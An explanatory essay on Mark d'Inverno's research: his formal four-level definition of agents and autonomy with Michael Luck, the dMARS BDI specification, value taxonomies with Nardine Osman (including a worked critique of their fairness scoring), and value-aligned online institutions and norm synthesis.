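# Mark d'Inverno on computational models of human values and value-aligned agents

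## Who is Mark d'Inverno, and how did he define an agent?

Mark d'Inverno is a computer scientist and jazz pianist. Since the 1990s he has worked on software agents, which are roughly programs that pursue goals on someone's behalf. More recently he has also worked on computational models of human values and on AI that supports musicians and other artists. In his first large project, he and the computer scientist Michael Luck defined mathematically what an agent is.

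He went to a comprehensive school in Southampton, according to his Goldsmiths homepage, and studied mathematics at Oxford, where he stayed for a master's degree in computation. He then took a doctorate in symbolic AI at University College London, with the thesis *Agents, agency and autonomy* (1998). Luck was a doctoral student there too, and the two shared an office in the computer science department, as d'Inverno and Luck (2001) recall in *Understanding Agent Systems*. D'Inverno taught at the University of Westminster before becoming professor of computer science at Goldsmiths, University of London, a post he held from 2006 to 2024, according to Academia Europaea's profile, *Mark d'Inverno*. He headed the computing department at Goldsmiths for four years and later joined the college's senior management.

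He is now professor of music and performing arts at Hong Kong Baptist University. He also holds an adjunct chair at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona (IIIA-CSIC), which first appointed him visiting professor in 2016, according to Academia Europaea. He has performed as a jazz pianist since the 1980s, according to his Hong Kong Baptist University profile. He and the guitarist and scientist François Pachet composed every tune on his quintet's album *Count On It*. All About Jazz reports that they documented the whole process so they could study it afterwards.

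Much of his later research concerns the value alignment problem, which his papers define, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as building AI whose behaviour provably accords with human values. A capable machine with the wrong objective will do harm, and the more capable it is, the worse the harm. Long before he took up this problem, d'Inverno had distinguished things that serve someone else's goals from things that generate their own.

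### Four levels

In the early 1990s researchers used the word "agent" in many different ways. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) collected some of their definitions. One group defined an agent as a "persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose", while another writer spoke only of "integrated reasoning processes". Many people also treated "agent" and "autonomous agent" as synonyms, which Luck and d'Inverno thought hid a useful distinction.

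Luck and d'Inverno wrote their own definitions in Z, a specification language that uses set theory and logic to describe software exactly. A Z description consists of modules called schemas. One schema can include another and add to it, so a writer can start with a very abstract description and add detail step by step. Z is also fairly close to code, which mattered to them because they saw their enterprise as "that of building programs".

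The 1995 paper has three levels: object, agent and autonomous agent. Luck and d'Inverno's *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development* adds a fourth, the entity, below them. Their book uses the same four levels under the name SMART (Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types).

An entity is a collection of attributes, and an attribute is any perceivable feature of the world, such as a tree being green or standing in a park. An object is an entity with a set of actions, which are discrete events that can change the environment. An agent is an object with at least one goal. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, written as a set of attributes that should become true.

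In d'Inverno's work, an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead the agent to create goals and that affects how it pursues them. A motivation is not itself a goal. Greed, for example, is not a state of the world that anyone could bring about, but it may lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

Luck and d'Inverno fill in the levels for a tea cup and for a robot that fits tyres to cars:

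| Level | What it adds | Tea cup | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Attributes | stable, hard | red, large, heavy |
| Object | Actions | support, store | lift, carry, hold |
| Agent | Goals | store tea | fix tyres, charge |
| Autonomous agent | Motivations | none | achievement, hunger |

Every Z schema of this kind has an upper part, which declares variables and their types, and a lower part, which constrains them. The upper part of the agent schema includes the whole object schema, so that an agent keeps its attributes and actions, and declares one new variable, a set of goals. The lower part requires only that this set not be empty. Anything that meets the object schema and has a goal is therefore an agent, even if it has no intelligence or perception.

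The levels also differ in what determines how a thing acts. For a plain object, a function takes the state of the environment and returns a subset of the actions the object can perform. For an agent, the function also takes the agent's goals and its current view of the environment, and for an autonomous agent it takes the motivations as well. Goals also affect perception. One function returns everything the agent could perceive from where it is, and a second uses the goals to select what it actually perceives. The tyre robot could perceive that the car is red and that a door is open, but while its goal is to fit tyres, it may perceive only the flat tyre.

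People tend to resist the idea that a cup can be an agent. Suppose a customer in a café has a half-full cup of tea. The customer wants the tea stored and the cup stores it, so Luck and d'Inverno count the cup as the customer's agent. In their view, the cup satisfies a goal without having one. A waiter who knows the customer is still drinking will leave the cup alone, but one who thinks the customer has finished will regard it as an object that serves no purpose and clear it away.

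In this sense, an object is an agent only while it serves someone's purpose. The same cup is just an object when it sits on an empty table, but it becomes an agent again, with a different goal, when someone places it upside down on a stack of papers to hold them down. It is never autonomous, because it has no motivations and so cannot generate its own goals.

The robot can be autonomous if it has motivations such as achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement normally leads it to generate goals of attaching tyres. When its power runs low, hunger leads it to drop the tyres and recharge. If it has worked so long that it may overheat, self-preservation leads it to generate the goal of pausing. For Luck and d'Inverno, the robot is autonomous because it generates these goals itself. Motivation also explains where goals originate. If every agent took its goals from another agent, the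 chain would have no beginning, so it must start with autonomous agents.

On this account an agent is either autonomous or not, so the two disagreed with colleagues who measured autonomy by degrees. K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin, for instance, tied an agent's autonomy to its share in making a decision. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, reply that this measures independence, not autonomy. A researcher who needs a co-author to finish a paper still chooses their own goals. The three accept independence as a practical stand-in for autonomy, since engineers can measure and adjust it.

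The distinction is most useful in a multiagent system, where several agents, software or human, interact. Luck and d'Inverno say that a user "engages" a computer terminal, because the terminal cannot refuse, whereas a secretary cooperates with the user, because a secretary can withdraw help at any point. Luck and colleagues apply the same distinction to a small office dispute. Steve is using a cup as a paperweight and Mark wants it for tea. Mark can try to share it, which will be awkward, persuade Steve to release it, or take it and risk a quarrel. None of these options requires the cup's agreement, but if Mark wanted Steve's help with a paper, he would have to show Steve some benefit in it.

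Agents that can refuse are hard to organise, so Lopez y Lopez, Luck and d'Inverno extended the framework to norms, which are rules that permit, require or forbid actions in a multiagent system. They wanted a model that programmers could implement and that covered what an agent needs to reason about its society. D'Inverno and Luck (2003) devoted a chapter to normative agents in the second edition of *Understanding Agent Systems*, and norms later became central to d'Inverno's work on online institutions.

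### dMARS

The four levels don't specify how an agent decides what to do next. For that, d'Inverno turned to a BDI system that was already in use. A BDI architecture is an agent design built on beliefs about the world, desires (or goals), and intentions, which are the plans the agent has committed to carrying out. The best-established BDI design was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). In *The dMARS architecture*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues list fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, air traffic management and business process control among its applications.

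dMARS, the distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System, was a later implementation of PRS, and d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues (1998), in *A formal specification of dMARS*, described it in Z. The journal version of 2004 added Michael Georgeff, one of the original designers of PRS, to the authors.

Someone who programs a dMARS agent mostly writes plans. A plan's trigger is the kind of event that makes it relevant. The plan may also have a context, a condition that must hold according to the agent's beliefs. Its body is a branching structure of actions and subgoals.

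For example, an agent that manages arrivals at an airport might go through this cycle when it receives a message that a runway has closed. The message becomes an event in the agent's event queue. When the agent takes the event from the queue, it searches its library for plans with a matching trigger. It might find two, one that sends incoming flights to the second runway and one that keeps them circling. It then checks each plan's context against its beliefs. If it believes that the second runway is open and that the aircraft have enough fuel to wait, both plans pass and it has to choose one. Suppose it chooses the second runway.

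Because the event came from outside, the chosen plan starts a new intention stack. The agent may have several stacks in progress, one for each matter it is dealing with. It selects a stack and takes the next step of the plan on top. If the step is an action, such as sending an aircraft a new instruction, the agent performs it. If the step is a subgoal, such as finding a free landing slot, the agent posts it to the event queue as a new event. The agent then finds a plan for the subgoal and puts that plan on top of the same stack, where the original plan stays underneath until the slot is found. Then the cycle starts again.

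Before the specification, anyone who wanted to know exactly how such an agent worked could read either the program or the BDI logics. The program mixed the design with incidental engineering decisions. In the logics, theorists such as Anand Rao and Georgeff had described how a rational agent's beliefs, desires and intentions ought to fit together, but the logics contain no event queue or stacks, and a programmer needed a good deal of guesswork to build a working system from them. D'Inverno and colleagues observe that developers had built a range of systems under the PRS name that differed from PRS in important ways.

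The Z version defines what a plan consists of, when a plan applies, and where a newly chosen plan goes. It also includes functions for choosing which event to handle first, which of several applicable plans to prefer, and which stack to advance, but the implementer has to supply their contents. That is sensible in a description of a general architecture, but it means two agents could both conform to the specification and treat the same closed runway quite differently.

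### Objections

Luck and d'Inverno accept that a rock, like a cup, can be an agent, for example when someone uses it to hammer in tent pegs. This seems to be the same loose usage they set out to correct. In the longer paper they even cite, with approval, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's warning that the word "agent" will become empty unless people keep it for systems that merit it. A cup meets none of the criteria in the stricter test that Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had proposed, under which agents work without direct intervention, interact with other agents, respond to changes around them and take the initiative in pursuing goals.

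Luck and d'Inverno concede that the cup example is counter-intuitive. They defend their definition by saying that they want to relate the existing kinds of agent to one another, and that lists of properties do this badly. Some researchers had listed mobility, for example, although the ability to move between computers distinguishes only one kind of agent. Starting from a minimal definition lets them say where each property enters. Rationality comes in with motivations, while mobility, personality and communication are optional at any level. In *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of their book, d'Inverno and Luck (2004) also deny that they meant to create "yet another agent definition".

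This is a fair answer as far as comparison goes, but the definition hardly distinguishes one piece of software from another. Luck and d'Inverno themselves remark that programmers always design programs to satisfy goals, which makes every program in use an agent by their definition. Only the further step from agent to autonomous agent separates them. The broad definition does encourage a habit of asking whose goal a thing serves, because nobody can apply it without an answer.

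Another objection is to using Z at all, since a specification describes how a program should behave but does not prove that any actual program behaves that way. Luck and d'Inverno make only modest claims on this point. They note that formal languages come with proof systems and with proof obligations, which are statements one must prove to show that a design is consistent, but they carry out no such proof for a running program. For the longer paper they used a tool called fuzz, which checks that the types in a Z document match. It can detect a formula that confuses a set of goals with a set of actions, but not a bad design.

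They call their approach pragmatic and claim that it clarifies concepts in a form programmers can build from. They do not claim that it justifies deploying an agent. Luck and colleagues warn that autonomy in their strong sense could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles, and that any safety-critical use demands "extreme caution and extensive testing". Even a full proof would not remove that concern, because a dMARS agent that provably met its specification would still carry out a badly written plan exactly as written.

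### Where do the goals come from?

The whole account of autonomy depends on motivation, but in the 1995 paper motivation has no inner structure. The authors introduce it as a given set, which in Z is a type whose contents the writer chooses not to describe. They say they have not addressed how goals arise from motivations. In the longer paper, Luck and d'Inverno keep the given set so that each implementer can choose a mechanism.

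Luck and colleagues sketch a model in which a motivation is a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is its kind, v is a number for its strength, and b indicates whether that strength is fixed or can vary. For example, hunger rises while the agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The agent acts on a motivation once its strength passes a threshold, or else on whichever motivation is strongest. To obtain a goal, it searches a repository of known goals and retrieves the one that would best serve its motivations, given the goals it already has. It can also abandon a goal if that would serve them better.

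A programmer could build this, so motivation is more than a label. But the mechanism explains much less about where an agent's goals originate than about how it chooses among them. Someone has to write the repository, name the motivations and decide how much each goal contributes to each motivation. Luck and d'Inverno define the robot's motivation of achievement in terms of fixing tyres onto cars on a production line, which is the factory's aim recast as a motivation. A sceptic could reasonably say that the chain of borrowed goals starts with the engineer, not the robot. Luck and colleagues come close to granting this when they write that nobody can control a strongly autonomous agent from outside, but its designers can choose motivations that constrain it from within.

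Luck and d'Inverno raise a further difficulty in a footnote. Whether something counts as a goal or a motivation depends on how one models the environment. If "having more money than anyone else" is among the attributes, it can be a goal, and if not, it is a motivation. They answer that such detailed attributes make models unnatural and blur a useful distinction. That may be good modelling advice, but this dependence on the model is hard to reconcile with their insistence that autonomy either exists or does not, whatever the context, since the same machine could be autonomous under one description of its surroundings and not under another.

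The dependence on motivation matters for value alignment because Luck and d'Inverno hold that an autonomous agent helps others only when helping serves some motivation of its own. In their view, even a gift to charity satisfies an inner drive, perhaps to help people or to keep up a good self-image. They regard unconditional benevolence as the opposite of autonomy, and they add that nobody can guarantee an autonomous agent will be truthful. A designer who wants such an agent to treat people well therefore has to give it motivations that lead it to do so. The framework includes motivations but doesn't specify what they should be. D'Inverno's later value taxonomy could help designers choose them.

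## How can human values be written down so that a computer can reason with them?

An agent motivated to be fair still needs a definition of fairness that a program can check. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), Nardine Osman, a researcher at IIIA-CSIC, and d'Inverno proposed a general format for such definitions. Their format, called a value taxonomy, is a graph that leads from an abstract value down to checkable conditions. Their longer paper, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), adds algorithms and a detailed comparison with social psychology.

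Researchers on value alignment seldom say what they mean by a value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in. They drew their sample from papers that cite four influential works, most of them about training models on human preferences, so the 82% figure partly reflects the selection. Their annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. But *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, also found that definitions were often shallow or missing.

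### What the model takes from psychology

Osman and d'Inverno rely mainly on two social psychologists, Shalom Schwartz and Meg Rohan. Schwartz holds that people everywhere share ten basic values, such as power, benevolence and universalism, but differ in how much importance they give to each. He asks people to rate each value from −1 (opposed to it) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). In his theory, values support or oppose one another. For example, power and achievement tend to conflict with benevolence and universalism, as Tzeng and Dignum (2025) note in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*.

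Osman and d'Inverno adopt Schwartz's idea that values guide behaviour, concern desirable actions or outcomes, and have an order of importance. They partly disagree with Schwartz's claim that values transcend specific situations, because they think a value's meaning can change with the context.

Rohan reviewed the field in 2000 and complained that inconsistent definitions were "epidemic". Rohan distinguished a person's own values from their perception of other people's values, and both from the values a group endorses. Osman and d'Inverno's model includes all three. Rohan also thought people rank things by what they contribute to "best possible living". For instance, someone who prizes power may want a new car because it shows superiority. Osman and d'Inverno treat owning the car as a checkable condition beneath the abstract value of power.

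They chose not to adopt Schwartz's ten values as a fixed list because new technologies keep bringing new values, and because communities disagree about what a value means as well as how much it matters. They report, for example, that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia hold quite different values. *VISPA* (2026), a method for steering language models, combines several value theories for a similar reason. The drawback of the open format is that a taxonomy drawn up by a few people in a workshop lacks the support that Schwartz's list has from surveys in many countries.

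### The taxonomy

Formally, a value taxonomy is a triple (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes of two kinds. A label node is a named concept, such as fairness, and a property node is a condition that a program can verify. E is a set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones. I is a function that gives each node an importance or leaves its importance undefined. In the published examples, importance runs from −1, for a value someone opposes, to 1.

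The arrows may not form a loop, but a node can have several parents. Equal treatment, for example, can be a child of both social justice and equality. Property nodes may appear only at the bottom, since a concrete condition cannot be more general than the concept it specifies.

Osman and d'Inverno also require importance to be coherent, which means that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's. They set three conditions on the aggregation:

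- Symmetry: the order of the children makes no difference.
- Idempotence: if every child has importance i, so does the parent.
- Monotonicity: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Together these conditions keep the parent's importance between that of its least and most important children, which makes the aggregation an average in a broad sense. The two authors use the ordinary mean, so children at 0.8 and 0.4 give a parent at 0.6. The median or the largest value would also satisfy the conditions.

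People rarely supply a weight for every node, so an algorithm fills in the rest. It gives a parent without a weight the average of its children's known weights, and it gives a child without a weight whatever value makes the average match its parent's weight. If all the weights are present but inconsistent, it reports an error and stops.

A context-based taxonomy keeps the nodes and arrows of the general taxonomy but has its own importance function. If a community finds a node irrelevant, it sets that node's importance to zero. A community that needs a new interpretation of a value first adds it to the general taxonomy, where others can find it.

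Each taxonomy also belongs to a particular person, program or group. Osman and d'Inverno write V with a superscript x for the values that x holds, and with x>y for what x believes y's values to be. A care robot could therefore store its beliefs about a patient's values separately from the hospital's, and those beliefs could differ from what the patient actually values. They leave open how a group settles on a single taxonomy.

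### Fairness in uHelp

Their running example is uHelp, an app from IIIA-CSIC that lets people find help within their social network, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party. Osman was one of its developers. When the team discussed the app with an association of single parents in Barcelona, the parents understood fairness as balanced give and take. They did not want members who kept asking for help and never offered any.

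This reading of fairness did not suit a group that supports older people, who should feel free to ask for help without volunteering in return. In that group, fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers.

The general taxonomy has room for both. Fairness divides into reciprocity and fair treatment. Under reciprocity is balanced give and take, with two property nodes, p1 and p2. Under fair treatment are balanced division of labour, with the property node p3, and fitting reward, which has no property node yet. After seeing the other group's reading, the single parents in the example decide that they care about even workloads too:

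| Property | What it compares | Importance to single parents | Importance to the older people's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | requests for help with offers of help | 0.8 | 0 |
| p2 | requests with the times a member was chosen to help | 0 | 0 |
| p3 | the actual spread of tasks with a perfectly even one | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Each property also needs a degree of satisfaction. For p3, a program measures the gap between the actual spread of tasks and an even one. Satisfaction is 1 when there is no gap, falls to 0 at a chosen threshold, and falls to −1 at the largest possible gap. With a threshold of 0.2, for instance, a gap of 0.02 gives a satisfaction of 0.9.

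The alignment score is the sum of each property's importance multiplied by its satisfaction, divided by the number of properties. In their worked example, Osman and d'Inverno change the single parents' weights to 1 for p1 and 0.5 for p3. They suppose that p1's satisfaction is 0.5, because the community's incentives for volunteering are only moderately effective, and that its rules for spreading tasks raise p3's to 0.9. The score is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

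This sum does not include the label nodes. Osman and d'Inverno accept that a machine might need only the property nodes to judge behaviour, but they think people need the rest of the graph to discuss and revise what a value means. That seems right, because if the two groups saw only p1 and p3, they might not notice that they were disagreeing about fairness.

### Checking the arithmetic

The formula for p1 is inverted. In the text, fairness means that members do not ask for more help than they give, but p1 holds when requests divided by offers is greater than 1, and its satisfaction rises with that ratio. A member who offers help ten times and asks once has a ratio of 0.1 and a satisfaction of −0.9, while one who asks ten times and offers once gets a positive score. The greedy member whom the parents wanted to discourage therefore scores highest. The formula for p2 has the same mistake, and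 inverting both ratios fixes it. The general definition of a property node in the same papers already has an example with the comparison the right way round. But the error is in both papers and remains in Osman and d'Inverno's February 2026 revision of the shorter one.

The score also divides by the wrong number. They call it a weighted average, which should divide by the sum of the weights, but they divide by the number of properties. Even a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would therefore score only 0.75. It is also unclear which properties to count. Their definition of a context-based taxonomy keeps every node of the general one, so the single parents should still have p2 with a weight of zero, but the published figure leaves it out.

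| Divide by | Score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| The two properties with non-zero weight (as published) | 0.475 | 0.75 |
| All three properties | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| The sum of the weights | 0.63 | 1 |

Dividing by the sum of the weights solves both problems, because a property with zero weight then does not affect the score. Since weights can be negative, the sum should use their absolute values. Without this change, scores from communities with different weights are not comparable.

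A smaller inconsistency is that the text measures satisfaction from 0 to 1, while the formulas use −1 to 1. A community that completely fails at something it values scores zero for it on the first scale but loses points on the second.

The algorithm that fills in missing weights can assign values outside the permitted range. Suppose a parent has importance 0.9 and one of its two children has 0.2. The parent's importance must be the mean of its children's, so the algorithm gives the other child 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6, although the maximum is 1. A range check would catch this error, but requiring the mean would still exclude a reasonable opinion, since someone can care a great deal about fairness while caring about only one of its two readings.

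The older people's group has the same problem. It gives even workloads an importance of 0.9 and reciprocity none, so fairness gets only 0.45 if the algorithm runs on the full graph. Osman and d'Inverno say that the upper nodes inherit the 0.9, but this is true only if the irrelevant branches are removed before averaging. The fault lies in the choice of the mean rather than in the model, because their three conditions also allow a node to take the highest importance among its children, which would give 0.9 in both cases.

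All of these faults are easy to repair, but the reversed ratio also points to a problem with the whole approach. Nothing in the model checks that a property node matches its label. A parent who saw "balanced give and take" in the diagram would agree with it, while the program rewarded the opposite.

### Can a condition stand for a value?

Osman and d'Inverno say that stakeholders agree on the abstract concepts and engineers define the property nodes, which gives engineers a good deal of power over what a value means in practice. In the earlier example, if an engineer lowers the threshold for p3 from 0.2 to 0.1, satisfaction drops from 0.9 to 0.8, even though the volunteers' behaviour hasn't changed. Osman and d'Inverno suggest that AI could learn some of the taxonomy from past behaviour, for stakeholders to approve or correct. They admit that learning makes mistakes and that many people lack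 the time or skill to specify their values formally. They call applying the model the greatest practical challenge.

Even a correct formula may miss what people mean. With its inverted ratio corrected, p1 would give its highest score to a member who constantly helps and hardly ever asks, which is generosity more than balance. The single parents worried about individual members, but the worked example scores a whole community, and Osman and d'Inverno do not explain how to get from one to the other. If a program added up all requests and all offers, a community in which half the members only took and half only gave would look perfectly balanced. Because fitting reward has no property node, it cannot affect the score, however much a community cares about it.

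Tzeng and Dignum agree that linking a value to behaviour requires a concrete definition, and cite the model for this, but they doubt that abstract values are easy to measure. In one of their examples, two people appeal to the same value, the good of the community, but one defends a polluting factory because it provides jobs and the other opposes it because of the pollution. They add that a definition that works today may be out of date later. The taxonomy handles both problems fairly well, since it can include competing interpretations of a value and people can add new ones. It cannot be used to determine which interpretation is right, and Osman and d'Inverno do not claim that it can.

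Averaging is harder to defend because it can hide a serious conflict. If two properties matter equally, a community that fully satisfies one and completely violates the other scores zero, the same as a community that is neutral on both. Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice of aggregation open, so a developer could report the lowest satisfaction alongside the average, or list every property separately. That would help, but the taxonomy still does not represent the opposition between values that is central to Schwartz's theory, because its arrows show only which concept is more general. There is some evidence that this opposition matters for AI. In the experiments in *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), steering a language model towards one value also shifted others, and the values most involved in these trade-offs lay close together on the circle in which Schwartz arranges them.

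Judging behaviour by measurable conditions can also look consequentialist, as if only outcomes counted. Osman and d'Inverno reply that a property can apply to an action itself, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable. But the score averages this rule with other properties, so enough success elsewhere can make up for a lie, which someone who thinks lying is never acceptable would deny. To respect such a rule, a system would have to check it separately before calculating the average.

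### Learning values from behaviour and text

Other researchers have tried to learn values instead of writing everything by hand. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from Osman and d'Inverno's description of values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour. Its method first learns what each value means from pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with a judgement of how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. It then infers from an agent's actions how much weight the agent gives to each value.

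They tested it on two simulations. In one, a firefighter balances professionalism against saving as many people as possible, whatever the consequences. In the other, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network, weighing sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned models predicted which of two action sequences an agent would prefer with over 99% accuracy for the firefighters and at least 95% for the drivers.

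The estimated weights were less reliable. One simulated driver gave sustainability 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same route. A method that infers the importance of values from behaviour may therefore predict what people do accurately but be wrong about why they do it. The simulated agents also chose by adding up weighted values, as the method assumes, and people may not. The method is openly consequentialist and treats values as a flat list, though Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues name value taxonomies as a possible extension.

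In an earlier study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues used real choices by 388 Swiss train travellers, who each picked between two routes nine times. A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of their choices on average, and three sets for three groups matched 84.5%. The largest group, about 262 people, cared mostly about comfort, about 88 cared mostly about time, and about 38 mostly about cost. Business travellers were more common in the time group and shoppers in the cost group, which makes the groups believable, though the gain in accuracy is small.

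The result for comfort needs some caution. The researchers defined a more comfortable route as one with fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one of these, they let the model determine which route was more comfortable. The single set of weights then put almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suggest that the model may have ranked these routes to fit the travellers' choices. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever travellers chose. A program that learned its own property nodes could go wrong in the same way.

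Values can also come from documents. *CAVA for Value Alignment* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, uses a neural system to extract value concepts from policy texts and then reasons about them with explicit symbolic arguments. It concludes that an easily interpreted symbolic part does not make the whole system explainable. The same would probably apply to a taxonomy drafted by a language model, since one could follow every step from the property nodes to the score and still not know why the model produced those properties.

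Developers of today's language models mostly do without explicit definitions of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI starts from written principles, but a model judges whether a response follows them, whereas Osman and d'Inverno would want a condition that can be checked. These methods can handle situations that nobody wrote a property for, but it is much harder to find out how a model interprets fairness. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 values in real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and sorted them into a four-level taxonomy. That taxonomy describes the model's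 behaviour after training, whereas Osman and d'Inverno want people to agree on a taxonomy first and then judge behaviour against it.

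## How can a community of people and machines be governed by its values?

A value taxonomy lets a program judge behaviour but doesn't improve it. To improve behaviour, d'Inverno and his colleagues rely on online institutions, spaces where people and software agents interact under enforced norms. The researchers first worked out how to enforce rules on agents whose inner workings they could not see, and later asked which values the rules should serve.

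### Rules for agents nobody can inspect

Anyone may send an agent into an open system such as an online market. Different people write these agents for different purposes and don't have to show each other their code. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues (2012) proposed governing the agents in much the same way that human institutions govern people. Their main example is a Spanish fish market. Its operators don't need to know what a buyer is thinking, because strict rules determine who may trade, when and how.

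The software version, which they call an electronic institution, divides the fish market into scenes for sellers' deliveries, buyers' registration, the auction and payment. Every agent takes a role, such as buyer, which determines where it may go and what it may say there. Agents can act only by sending messages, but a message can itself be an action, like a move in a chess game played by post.

If a buyer's agent bids €50 for a box of fish in an English auction after someone has offered €60, the bid has no effect, because each bid must beat the last. If a bid is valid and wins, the software deducts the price from the buyer's credit. The institution filters what the agent tries to do but does not control how it reasons, so the agent may be badly written or dishonest.

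D'Inverno and colleagues specified all this in the specification language Z and described software tools for designing and running such institutions. But the model contains no values and, by design, takes no account of what the participants want. One could use it to run an orderly auction whose rules favour the largest buyers.

### Conscientious design

In 2016 d'Inverno, Noriega, Verhagen and a fourth researcher called on their field to take more responsibility for the online systems it helped to create. In *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*, they worried most about "hidden agency", meaning things a system does, or lets others do, without its users being fully aware of them. In one of their examples, researchers collected the data of 70,000 users of the dating site OKCupid and put it online. The published data left out real names, but others could easily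 have linked the intimate details to real people.

In the manifesto, d'Inverno and his co-authors also warned of psychological, social and political harm from AI systems that people had adopted faster than anyone could study them. They feared that by the time anyone understood the side effects, it might be too late to control them. The manifesto hardly mentions loss of control over very capable machines. They held that AI researchers have a "moral responsibility" to act because they helped to build the technology. They called for better design, not new laws, and suggested that researchers could build conscientious systems from scratch, test existing ones, and write small apps that warn users when a service conflicts with their values. Five years later, in *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) were more concerned about the agents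 themselves, which they thought could be incompetent, untrustworthy or even malevolent.

Conscientious design is their method for building stakeholders' values into online institutions. It sorts values into three categories. Thoroughness covers technical quality, such as reliability and security. Mindfulness is mainly about effects on individual users, and responsibility about effects on other people and society. The boundaries are loose. Privacy, for example, comes under responsibility in the manifesto and under mindfulness in the 2021 article. Noriega and colleagues consider it an advantage that a principle can fit several categories. That is reasonable if designers use the categories as a checklist, but the overlap makes the categories less useful for classifying values.

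The other main tool is the WIT design pattern, which describes a single system as world, institution and technology. The world is the part of reality that matters to the system, the institution is its rules, and the technology is the software that implements them. For example, when a passenger reports through the Uber app that a pick-up isn't happening, the passenger and the car are in the world. The institution includes the rule that the report has no effect if the driver is about to arrive, and that otherwise the passenger is told another driver is coming. The technology is the code that receives the report and applies the rule.

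Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, want such a system to have three properties:

- Cohesiveness: the world, the rules and the software stay in step. An app that recorded a pick-up that never happened would fail this test.
- Integrity: only admitted agents can take part, and nobody can corrupt the data.
- Compatibility: the system fits the laws, technical standards and customs around it.

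### From a word to a rule

In *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues offer eleven rules of thumb for turning values into something a system can enforce. They illustrate the rules with Easyrider, an imaginary website for train tickets. A railway company owns the site, and its users are human passengers and travel agencies, which are software agents that buy and resell tickets.

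Convenience is one thing passengers care about, but it is too vague to program, so the designers break it down into more specific values, such as flexibility. They then ask what flexibility would allow and what would help bring it about. They answer that people could buy tickets at the last minute, and that later deadlines and ticket machines at stations would help.

The engineer turns these ideas into parts of the system. The later deadline becomes a norm that lets passengers buy or return a ticket until five minutes before departure. The ticket machines give passengers a new way to act, but they cost money and need rules of their own, so the railway has to decide whether they are worth it. Designers can also promote a value by giving people information. The railway could, for example, put up banners about the environmental benefits of trains.

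Finally, the designers choose something to count and a threshold for success. Here, flexibility is satisfied if late purchases make up more than 10% of sales. Each stakeholder combines the results for all their values into an overall judgement. If someone is dissatisfied, the designers go back and revise the steps.

The procedure is clear, but this measure is poor. Flexibility is the freedom to buy late, and people can value that freedom without using it. If the railway introduced a large discount for early booking, late sales might fall below 10% even though the five-minute rule had not changed. The measure also ignores returns, which the norm allows and which matter because the railway wants 60% to 80% of the seats in a carriage occupied. Since sales and returns close at the same moment, nobody can buy a seat that a passenger gives up at the last minute.

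Easyrider is a toy example, as Noriega and colleagues say, so it explains the method without providing evidence that it works. They also use "provably aligned" loosely. In the 2023 paper, they explain that they mean alignment can be determined objectively, not necessarily by mathematical proof.

### Which rule is best?

A designer can't tell from the heuristics why the deadline should be five minutes and not thirty. Researchers at IIIA-CSIC developed a way to compare such options in *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), which d'Inverno did not co-author. They treat a value as a set of preferences between states of the world. A norm affects which states come about, and its alignment with the value is the resulting rise or fall in preference. For instance, someone who measures gender equality by the pay gap could simulate a company that has to publish its salaries. If the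 gap narrows over the simulated years, the rule scores well. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* singles out this proposal because researchers often assume that a norm promotes a value to some degree without defining the mathematics.

Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra then automated the search for good norms in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*. They gave each norm settings that a program can adjust, such as the rate of a tax, and looked for the settings that best promote a value. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes their test case, a simulated taxing game in which they synthesised the norms that best promoted values such as equality and fairness.

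They also measure how much each norm contributes, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. It averages what a norm adds over every possible order of introducing the norms. For example, a fine for tax evasion may achieve nothing alone but a great deal once there are inspections, and the average counts both cases. In a longer paper, *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022), Montes and Sierra also check how compatible several values are under the same set of norms.

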